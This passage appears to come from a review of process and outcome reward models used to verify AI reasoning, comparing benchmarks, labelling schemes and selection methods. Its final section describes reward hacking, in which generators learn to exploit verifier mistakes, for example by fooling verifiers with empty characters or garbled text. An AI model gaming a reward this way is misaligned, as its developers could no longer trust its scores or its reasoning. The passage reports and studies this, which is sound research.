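| PRM trained on PRM800K | 38.2% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 53.9% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 58.1% | 66% |

Every open PRM in the comparison averaged below 50%, except the team's two final models. PRMs that miss these errors can still do well in best-of-8, which gives credit for any right answer, even if the reasoning is flawed.

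The team also found that Math-Shepherd's PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and two EurusPRM models each gave their lowest step score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell at random in a ten-step solution, it would be on the final step 10% of the time. The final step usually states the answer, and the lowest score strongly affects both the product and the minimum of the step scores, so these PRMs often ranked solutions by their answers, much as an ORM would.

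The team attributes this shift to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-n accuracy. Rollout labels could produce the same pattern without such tuning. In a solution with a wrong answer, the final step is always labeled 0, while earlier steps may have higher labels because some rollouts from them reached the right answer. A PRM that learned those labels well would often score the last step lowest.

### Hard labels, soft labels and combined scores

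The Qwen team trained PRMs on three million examples to compare hard and soft rollout labels, and the two gave similar results. The team then removed every example in which the rollouts and the model judge disagreed about where the error was, which left 1.5 million. PRMs trained on this cleaner data did substantially better with hard labels than with soft ones on both best-of-8 and *ProcessBench*.

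With soft labels, a correct step on a difficult problem may get a label of 0.3 and look much like a bad step. Hard labels usually avoid this but mark many bad steps as correct. The model judge can catch some of those, which the filter then removes. This may be why hard labels became better only after filtering. Luo and colleagues, who used no such filter, found soft labels more accurate.

The team also varied how many completions had to succeed before a step counted as correct. Raising the requirement made both test results worse, so they kept the usual rule that one success is enough.

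The type of label affects how to combine step scores too. Multiplying the scores makes sense when each one is the chance that a step is correct, but a rollout score already estimates the chance of eventual success. Suppose that two solutions to a hard problem have these rollout scores:

| | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
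| Solution B | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Solution A became more likely to succeed as it completed the hard part, and the verifier now rates its answer as certain to be correct. But the product and the minimum of the step scores both rank B higher because A's early scores were low.

The Qwen team recommends using the last score for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the product or minimum for those trained on human or model-judged labels. They report in their summary that the last score was significantly better across several rollout-trained PRMs, but their detailed results are less consistent. Three published PRMs trained on rollout labels averaged 64.1%, 63.9% and 63.1% with the last score, but 64.2%, 64.2% and 64.9% with the product. The team also acknowledges that using only the last score defeats the purpose of scoring each step.

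### The agreement filter

The filter keeps a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge place the first error at the same step, or both find no error. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on those solutions was much better on *ProcessBench* than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the model-judged labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly changed, so best-of-8 testing alone would have given little reason to adopt the filter.

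Rollouts and a judge make different kinds of mistake, so when both name the same step, the label is more likely to be right.

When a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, the filter mostly removes the wrong label rather than correcting it. If at least one completion succeeds from every step, the rollout labels mark the whole solution as correct. The filter then discards the solution if the judge finds the error, but keeps it as a sound example if the judge misses it. The solution stays in the data with its error marked only if all eight completions from the faulty step fail, even though the original solution reached the right answer from there. As with PRM800K, the PRM therefore learns about such errors mainly from solutions with wrong answers.

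The Qwen team used hard labels and the filter to train its two final models. The table compares them with the team's own ORM.

| Verifier | Best-of-8 | *ProcessBench* F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM | 68.9% | 38.9 |

The larger process reward model (PRM) and the outcome reward model (ORM) differ by 0.4 points in best-of-8 and by 39.4 points in finding errors. Some of the gap in finding errors comes from the test format, because the ORM had to score each partial solution, which it was not trained to do. It still scored higher than several open PRMs.

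### Harder solutions and newer models

The larger PRM scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench* but 37.3 on the same task in *Hard2Verify*. Pandit and colleagues built *Hard2Verify* from 80 olympiad problems set in 2024 or later, with solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a verifier can't judge them by recalling a final answer. A step also counts as wrong if it relies on a result without adequate justification.

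The test scores verifiers on every step, on whole solutions and on locating the first error, each time with the harmonic mean that *ProcessBench* uses:

| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
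| GPT-4.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |

Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers accept nearly every step. The Qwen PRM's accuracies on correct and wrong steps have a harmonic mean of 35.5 and an ordinary mean of 55.8, so it accepted about 90% of correct steps and caught about 22% of wrong ones. They converted PRM scores to verdicts with a fixed cutoff, and a stricter one might have caught more errors.

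GPT-5 was much better at rejecting a faulty solution than at naming its first error. The whole-solution score is more relevant for selecting a finished solution, while the error's location matters for training a generator on step scores.

These results are from October 2025. In August 2026, *Reasoning Jury* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on the steps of *Hard2Verify* and reported 83.9, slightly below GPT-5's score. The two studies used different instructions, so this doesn't show that the newer model is worse, but it also gives no sign of rapid progress. *Reasoning Jury* left out *ProcessBench* because its solutions are much shorter.

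On the 94 held-out proofs that Kong and colleagues used in July 2026, their system of eight verdicts scored 82.1 on the same harmonic mean, and GPT-5.5 scored about 71.

### Tests outside mathematics

Several newer tests apply these methods to other subjects. *LSR-Ben* (2026) uses *ProcessBench*'s scoring for logic and science. *PRIME* (2026), unrelated to the training method of the same name, covers mathematics and engineering and penalises verifiers that accept a right answer with an inconsistent derivation. On *MedPRMBench*, GPT-5.4 had the highest PRMScore of the prompted models, 75.4, followed by GPT-5.2 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 73.7. A released medical PRM caught 83.8% of wrong steps but scored only 56.1, because it also flagged many correct ones.

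Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, also checked whether a model could explain what was wrong with a solution. Their five datasets cover medicine, university-level mathematics and science, programming, and a mixture of law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and described or located the errors. A Claude model then compared each verifier's explanation with the expert's.

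The table shows results on medical questions, chosen mostly because GPT-4 had answered them wrongly, and on graduate-level science questions with deliberately deceptive solutions.

| Test | Verifier | Sound solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Error correctly identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | o3-mini | 100% | 78.1% | 66.2% |
| Medicine | Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 23.8% | 5.0% |
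| Medicine | One clinician | 91.9% | 44.4% | 34.4% |
| Science | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.1% | 92.1% | 65.4% |
| Science | o3-mini | 55.5% | 95.8% | 61.8% |
| Science | GPT-4o | 65.9% | 74.9% | 41.0% |

On the science questions, the models erred in the opposite direction from most PRMs, rejecting a third or more of the sound solutions. As with proofs, they rejected some flawed solutions for the wrong reason. o3-mini rejected 95.8% of the flawed solutions but identified the error in only 61.8%. Overall, GPT-4o distinguished sound solutions from flawed ones about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it was 24 points worse at identifying errors.

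The programming dataset includes a close parallel to a correct answer reached through unsound reasoning. The verifier reads a program and an argument about whether it works, and has to find the flaw in the argument. When the argument reached the wrong verdict on the program, o3-mini found the flaw 59.9% of the time, compared with only 23.6% when the argument reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. No other model did better in the second case. A verifier that knows the verdict is wrong can infer that the argument contains an error, but it has no such clue when the verdict is right.

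Human programmers did little better on these arguments, matching the reference explanation 26.4% of the time. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from disagreement about what counts as the main flaw. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are likely to score higher.

### Whether a rationale helps the reader

A person who reads a model's rationale is also acting as a verifier. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well a rationale lets its reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A reader first judges an answer without seeing the rationale, and a reader then judges it with the rationale. The researchers divide the cases into four groups, by whether the answer is right or wrong ($R$ or $W$) and whether the judgement without the rationale was correct or mistaken ($+$ or $-$). If $v$ is the share of correct judgements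 with the rationale in each group, the measure is

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac14\left(v_{R+}+v_{R-}+v_{W+}+v_{W-}\right)$$

$v_{\text{bal}}$ gives equal weight to accuracy on right answers and accuracy on wrong ones, so a reader can't score well just by trusting a usually accurate model. If 90% of answers are right, a reader who accepts every answer is correct 90% of the time but gets a $v_{\text{bal}}$ of 0.5.

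In a study with 19 undergraduates and 40 competition problems, the rationales did not help the students judge answers. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without them and 80.9% with them, a difference of about four judgements out of 152. The main experiments used three small language models as readers, whose judgements agreed moderately with the students' (kappa of about 0.5).

More accurate generators did not write more useful rationales. Across seven models and five test sets, the most accurate tended to have some of the lowest $v_{\text{bal}}$ scores, mainly because readers accepted more of their wrong answers. The researchers also tested Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, at different stages of its training. After the model was trained on people's preferences between responses, its rationales led readers to reject fewer wrong answers on GSM8K. Among the wrong answers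 that readers had accepted without a rationale, the share they rejected with one fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that this training made mistaken rationales more fluent.

The $v_{\text{bal}}$ score still depends on whether the final answer is correct. If a reader finds a real flaw in the reasoning for a correct answer and concludes that the answer is wrong, the score counts that judgement as a mistake. A persuasive but invalid rationale for a correct answer improves the score. The score therefore measures how well readers detect wrong answers, which is useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a model, but it can't replace a test of whether the reasoning is sound.

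Rewriting the rationales in a clearer style did not consistently help readers, and neither did expressing more doubt when the model was less confident. Zhu and colleagues had more success with rewrites that added information. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.02 to 0.08. This method did not reliably help with factual questions, but having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones raised $v_{\text{bal}}$ by 0.03 to 0.09.

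## Step scores against whole-solution scores in selection

In the best-known result in favour of step labels, Lightman and colleagues trained a process reward model on human step labels for solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. It selected more correct answers than an outcome reward model or majority voting. Most developers have no human step labels for their subject, and current models write much longer solutions. Under those conditions, scoring the whole solution once may select at least as well as scoring each step.

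### Four verifiers under one protocol

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares four types of verifier, trained from the same base models, on the same candidate solutions. The standard outcome reward model (ORM) and standard process reward model (PRM) output scores directly. The generative ORM writes a critique and then one verdict on the answer. The generative PRM gives a verdict on each step, as ThinkPRM does, and stops at the first step it rejects.

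For mathematics, the researchers trained all four verifiers on PRM800K and had them choose among 16 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The standard PRM beat the standard ORM, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the standard ORM did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers beat both standard ones, and the generative ORM did slightly better than the generative PRM. Step labels therefore gave an advantage only to the standard verifiers, which output a score directly.

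For the ORMs in this experiment, Lee and colleagues labelled a solution correct only if the annotators had accepted every step, rather than judging it by its final answer alone. The ORM and PRM labels therefore came from the same human judgements, but only the step labels showed where the error was. The standard PRM's lead agrees with Lightman and colleagues' small-scale experiment, in which locating errors helped even after solutions with unsound reasoning were no longer labelled correct.

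The second experiment used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option questions in 14 subjects, including law, history, health and engineering. The training set had 84,098 solutions to 5,750 questions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, given the correct answer, labeled the steps by finding the first bad one in each solution. This time the ORMs were trained on labels for the final answer only. The table gives the share of correct answers when 14-billion-parameter verifiers chose among 16 solutions from each generator.

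| Generator | Majority voting | Standard ORM | Standard PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% | 84.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% | 85.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% | 73.2% |
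| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% | 90.2% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% |

The generative ORM was best with every generator and led the other three verifiers by more than 3.5 points on average. Lee and colleagues call the generative PRM uncompetitive, which is fair when there are few candidates. With four candidates, it averaged 60.9%, compared with 62.5% for the standard ORM. With 16, it had caught up with both standard verifiers. Step labels did little harm to the standard verifiers, but neither PRM gained anything from them.

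The generative ORM also led on GPQA's science questions. On medical and legal exams, both generative types clearly beat the standard ones. The generative types also needed less training data. When the researchers trained each verifier on a single subject, the standard types lost much of their accuracy and the generative types lost little. But the generative ORM was slower, taking about 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 seconds for the standard verifiers.

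All these results measure answer accuracy, so they don't show which verifier picks sounder reasoning. The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning could be large on MMLU-Pro, where Llama 3.1 8B answers half of the questions correctly. If it either solved a question soundly or guessed blindly among ten options, about 11% of its right answers would be guesses. A PRM that gave those solutions low scores would lose measured accuracy, while an ORM trained on answer-only labels learns to predict answer correctness directly.

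A generative verifier can reach the correct verdict even when its critique is flawed. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared models' critiques with human ones on pairs of general chatbot responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict with a flawed critique 26% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model did so 44% of the time.

### How errors add up over a long solution

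Lee and colleagues give two reasons for the PRMs' poor results, length and noisy labels. The effect of length is easiest to see in a verifier that accepts a solution only if it accepts every step. Suppose it accepts each sound step with probability 0.98, independently of the others. It then accepts a sound solution of $T$ steps with probability

$$0.98^{T}: \qquad 0.98^{10} = 82\%, \qquad 0.98^{50} = 36\%$$

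To accept 82% of sound 50-step solutions, it would have to accept each sound step with probability 0.996.

Selection still depends on the acceptance rate for unsound solutions divided by the rate for sound ones. Suppose each unsound solution has one bad step, which the verifier misses 30% of the time.

| Solution | Accepted with 5 steps | Accepted with 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 36% |
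| One bad step | 28% | 11% |

At either length, the verifier accepts unsound solutions about 0.31 times as often as sound ones. If all the candidates are equally long, the errors on sound steps cancel out of this ratio, and longer solutions only require more samples. But when a short unsound solution is compared with a long sound one, the ratio rises to 0.76, because the short one passes 28% of the time and the long one 36%. The verifier is then biased toward short solutions, which is most harmful on hard problems that need a long argument.

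Assuming that errors are independent is pessimistic, because a verifier whose mistakes cluster in certain solutions rejects fewer sound solutions. In the extreme case, if it misjudged either every step of a solution or none, it would accept 98% of sound solutions, whatever their length.

Lee and colleagues prove a more general version for graded scores. A PRM that multiplies its step scores adds their logarithms, so the errors in those logarithms add up too. If $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the error per step, errors more than $k$ steps apart are uncorrelated, and nearby errors can cancel only up to a covariance of $-\rho$, then

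$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\log \hat f - \log f)^2\big] \;\ge\; (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T$$

where $f$ is the true chance that the solution is correct and $\hat f$ is the PRM's estimate. The expected error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an ORM, the corresponding upper bound doesn't depend on $T$.

The bound for PRMs explains why multiplying many noisy scores is fragile. It doesn't establish that ORMs avoid this problem, because the researchers assume that an ORM's error doesn't grow with solution length. An ORM that gives one verdict on a 50-step solution could also miss more errors than it would in a shorter one. The proof concerns the product of the step scores, whereas the main experiments used the minimum. The proof also assumes that a right answer implies that every step was right.

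The measurements support the length explanation mainly for the generative PRM. As solutions got longer, both PRMs became worse than the ORMs at predicting whether the answer was right. Lee and colleagues also correlated the average number of steps in each of 14 subjects with each verifier's improvement over majority voting. The correlation was −0.61 for the generative PRM, −0.06 for the standard PRM, 0.32 for the standard ORM and 0.40 for the generative ORM. Only the generative PRM's correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which for 14 subjects requires a correlation above about 0.53 in size.

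### Noisy labels and discarded critiques

To study label noise, the researchers flipped some of PRM800K's human step labels before training. The standard PRM deteriorated quickly, while the generative PRM was more robust.

This shows that noise can harm a PRM, but not how much of the MMLU-Pro result is due to noise. Lee and colleagues partly tested this by having Gemini 2.0 Flash relabel the solutions, which replaced about 60% of the step labels. With 16 candidates from Llama 3.1 8B, the standard PRM rose from 65.6% to 66.6% and the generative PRM from 64.3% to 64.8%, while the generative ORM reached 70.0%. Either Gemini's labels were also poor, or noise accounts for only a small part of the gap.

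Filtering the training critiques caused another problem for the generative PRM. A critique for the generative ORM had to match one label, but a critique for the generative PRM had to match every step label up to the first error, so long solutions dropped out more often. The filter kept 51% of the critiques for the ORM and 28% for the PRM. For engineering, which had especially long solutions, it kept 37% for the ORM and 14% for the PRM. The generative PRM then had to judge longer solutions than most of those it had trained on.

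The generative PRM beat majority voting by the smallest margin in subjects where the filter changed the distribution of solution lengths most. But a looser filter, which kept 46% of the critiques and brought solution lengths closer to those in the test, raised accuracy with 16 candidates by only about half a point. The difficulty of judging long solutions may be why the filter removed them, rather than a result of their removal.

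### Solutions that repair their own mistakes

Length causes a different problem when the generator makes mistakes and fixes them. In the earlier baker example, the model corrects its multiplication, so the final argument is sound. A verifier that stops at the first error rejects the solution before reaching the correction. A PRM that takes the minimum or product of its step scores will likely reject it too, because later steps can't make up for a low score.

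Solutions that contain repaired mistakes become more common as reasoning gets longer. If a model makes a mistake in 3% of its steps, 78% of its 50-step solutions contain at least one mistake, even if the model repairs them all. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its model wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on competition problems from 2024, and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

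Lee and colleagues tested the four verifiers on the 521 solutions in *ProcessBench* (15.3% of the benchmark) that have a wrong step but a right answer. The Qwen team tested its PRMs on the same solutions and gave a verifier credit for locating the error, whereas Lee and colleagues treated the solutions as successful recoveries and gave credit for accepting them. A verifier that rejects such a solution because of its error can therefore succeed on the Qwen team's test and fail on Lee and colleagues' test.

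Both PRMs did badly on Lee and colleagues' version. When the researchers increased the base model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the ORMs improved and the PRMs got worse. The researchers suggest that larger PRMs follow their training more closely and treat everything after an error as wrong. But a larger PRM that had only become better at finding errors would produce the same result.

The right interpretation depends on how many of the 521 solutions repair their mistakes, which the test doesn't measure. Rejecting a solution is correct if its answer still depends on the false step. The older models that wrote these solutions seldom corrected their mistakes, unlike current models, so many of the solutions are probably unsound.

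Lee and colleagues checked whether the ORMs had merely memorised answers by replacing the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions and leaving the final step unchanged. The ORMs' performance fell sharply, and fell further for the larger models, so they were using the intermediate text. This doesn't show that the ORMs could tell a repaired mistake from an unrepaired one, because borrowed steps would make almost any solution incoherent.

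Yang and colleagues' tests comparing repaired solutions with error-free ones provide better evidence that PRMs reject repaired solutions. An early mistake may still be a useful warning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models are especially vulnerable to errors at the start of a solution and have limited ability to recover from them.

### Proposed remedies

One option is to change the step labels, as Yang and colleagues did, so that steps can count as correct again after a mistake is repaired. Their method needs a language model strong enough to trace which steps depend on the mistake, and they lacked the computing power to test it at larger scale.

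Rollout labels have the opposite fault, since a mistake that the model later repairs can get a positive label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a language model check the rollout for corrections. A step keeps its positive label only if it is valid and the later reasoning builds on it without correcting it. This prevents the PRM from learning that a repairable mistake is a correct step, but it doesn't determine how that mistake should affect the score of the whole solution.

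The rule for combining step scores into a solution score can undo the benefit of better labels. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* assumes that a chain of reasoning is correct exactly when every step is correct, which is false for a solution that makes a mistake and later corrects it. The conditional reward model of Zhang and colleagues keeps the score low once it classifies an error as fatal. This is useful if the error ruins the solution, but if the classification is wrong, no later correction can raise the score. A more exact rule would ignore abandoned steps and take the minimum score among the steps that the final answer still depends on.

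Other methods combine step scores with a judgement of the whole solution. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) does this for the long reasoning that models write before their final response, but its training needs high-quality pairs of reasoning and response. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on both step and answer labels. Its method selected a right answer on MATH-500 74.4% of the time, averaged over six generators and 8 to 128 candidates. Conditional reward modelling scored 72.1% with step labels and 73.4% with both kinds. These figures again measure only whether the final answer was right.

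Many PRMs can't process long solutions. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* notes that most open PRMs accept about 4,000 tokens, while a reasoning model's output can reach 32,000. If the model writes a separate final response, a verifier can score that response alone, as Petrov and colleagues do with proofs. The response is shorter and usually leaves out abandoned attempts, but it may also omit necessary steps.

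### Agreement among several models

A system can also choose an answer without a trained verifier. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve each problem once and took the most common answer. In the main comparison, every method chose among the same 12 solutions by Qwen3-235B. The four models saw neither those solutions nor one another's work.

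| Method | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) | GPQA (198) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over the 12 solutions | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 92.8% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 94.6% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| AceMath-72B-RM, an ORM | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 30.3% |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 93.6% | 33.3% | 36.7% | 26.8% |
| Agreement among four models | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
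| Perfect selector | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

Agreement was best or tied for best on every test, but its five-problem lead over the ORM on MATH-500 and its lead over the larger Qwen PRM on GPQA could both be due to chance. Even ordinary majority voting beat all four trained verifiers on GPQA, which lies outside their mathematical training. The ORM did at least as well as every PRM on the three mathematics tests, but the verifiers differ in size and training data, so this isn't a controlled comparison of labels.

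Agreement works when different models make different mistakes and fails when they share a misconception. Liu estimates how often all $M$ models give the same wrong answer as

$$s^{M}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^{M}\big]$$

where $p$ is the chance that a model solves a given problem, which varies with the problem's difficulty, and $s$ is the chance that a mistaken model gives the most popular wrong answer. Suppose four models each have 50% accuracy. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 6% of problems. With the correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different companies, all four would be wrong on about 26%. If $s$ is 0.5, they would all give the same wrong answer on about 1.6% of problems.

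All four models gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. When all four agreed, their answer was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro. A stricter agreement threshold can't remove those errors, since all four models already agree.

Part of the panel's advantage comes from adding other strong solvers. Liu tried to separate this from the effect of diversity by comparing panels of distinct models with repeated samples from one model of similar accuracy. The panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024. Liu acknowledges that a panel may not beat its best member if one model is much stronger than the rest. The method needs a full solution from each model, but a system can start with two models and run the others only if the first two give different answers. On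 MATH-500 this took an average of 2.2 solutions per problem.

Agreement among models, like majority voting, provides no basis for choosing between a sound solution and an unsound one with the same answer. Liu's comparison doesn't credit PRMs for making that choice, even though they read every step. A system could combine the methods, using agreement among models to select the answer and a step verifier to pick a solution that reaches it.

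### When the score becomes a training reward

Selection leaves the generator unchanged. If developers instead use the verifier's score as a reward in reinforcement learning, the generator learns to produce whatever scores highly, including text that exploits the verifier's mistakes. Researchers call this exploitation reward hacking.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), DeepSeek gave three reasons for not using a PRM to train the model. The first two were that steps are hard to define in general reasoning, and that intermediate steps are hard to check because automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. The third was that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates the process. The paper also says that PRMs are good at reranking a model's best responses and can help guide a search, but that these benefits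 are too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. This objection is therefore weak evidence against using PRMs in selection. DeepSeek later used learned scores to reward a generator for proofs, which have no final answer to check.

Whole-solution verifiers can be fooled too. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that only had to decide whether a final answer matched the reference. Adding a small general model to a rule-based checker raised the trained generator's average score from 55.0% to 57.3%. Fine-tuning the small model for this task made it more accurate on a fixed test, but training with the fine-tuned version reached only 55.6%, because the generator learned to fool it. Verifiers that wrote out their reasoning were easily misled by empty characters and garbled text, while those that output a verdict directly were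 much more robust. A generative ORM's advantage in selection may therefore not carry over to training.

Some recent designs use step scores only where an answer check gives no information. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) builds on GRPO, a training method that samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes the generator more likely to produce those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, all the solutions score the same and the generator learns nothing from the reward. With a 5% success rate and eight samples, every answer is wrong 66% of the time.

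VeriGate follows the answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers. It turns to the PRM only when every answer is wrong. The value of a step is then the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the average for the group:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k\ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of solution $i$, and $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation over all steps in the group. The researchers prove that adding the same amount to every $c$ has no effect, which blocks one form of reward hacking. But if a phrase adds the same amount to every step score $r$, $c$ rises more for early steps and longer solutions, so some incentive to use the phrase remains.

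The table gives the average accuracy of the generators on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%. These figures average the relative gains on each test, and most of each average comes from small tests with low scores. The average gains are 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. When the reward was based on the product of PRM scores, adding the restriction on when to use the PRM raised the smaller model's average from 10.0% to 26.7%.

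The researchers also looked for reward hacking by using a second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, to score the trained models' solutions to hard problems. The generator trained on the product of Qwen's PRM scores received 0.51 from Qwen's PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's, which is good evidence of hacking. VeriGate's generator received 0.20 from Qwen's and 0.14 from Math-Shepherd's. These scores are weaker evidence of better reasoning, since Math-Shepherd's PRM misses most errors in solutions with right answers.

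VeriGate can't penalise an unsound solution that reaches the right answer. It ignores step scores once any solution in the group has the right answer, so that solution gets the same reward as a sound one. Mixing process and outcome rewards on every problem would make step scores count in these cases too. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) trained small models with a weight of 0.9 on the process reward and 0.1 on the outcome reward, and used GPT-4o to look for errors in their reasoning. Models trained on the process reward alone often contradicted themselves, while those trained on the mixture made fewer catastrophic errors. The study rated the validity of the reasoning on only 45 questions, but unlike most of these comparisons, it measured reasoning as well as answers.
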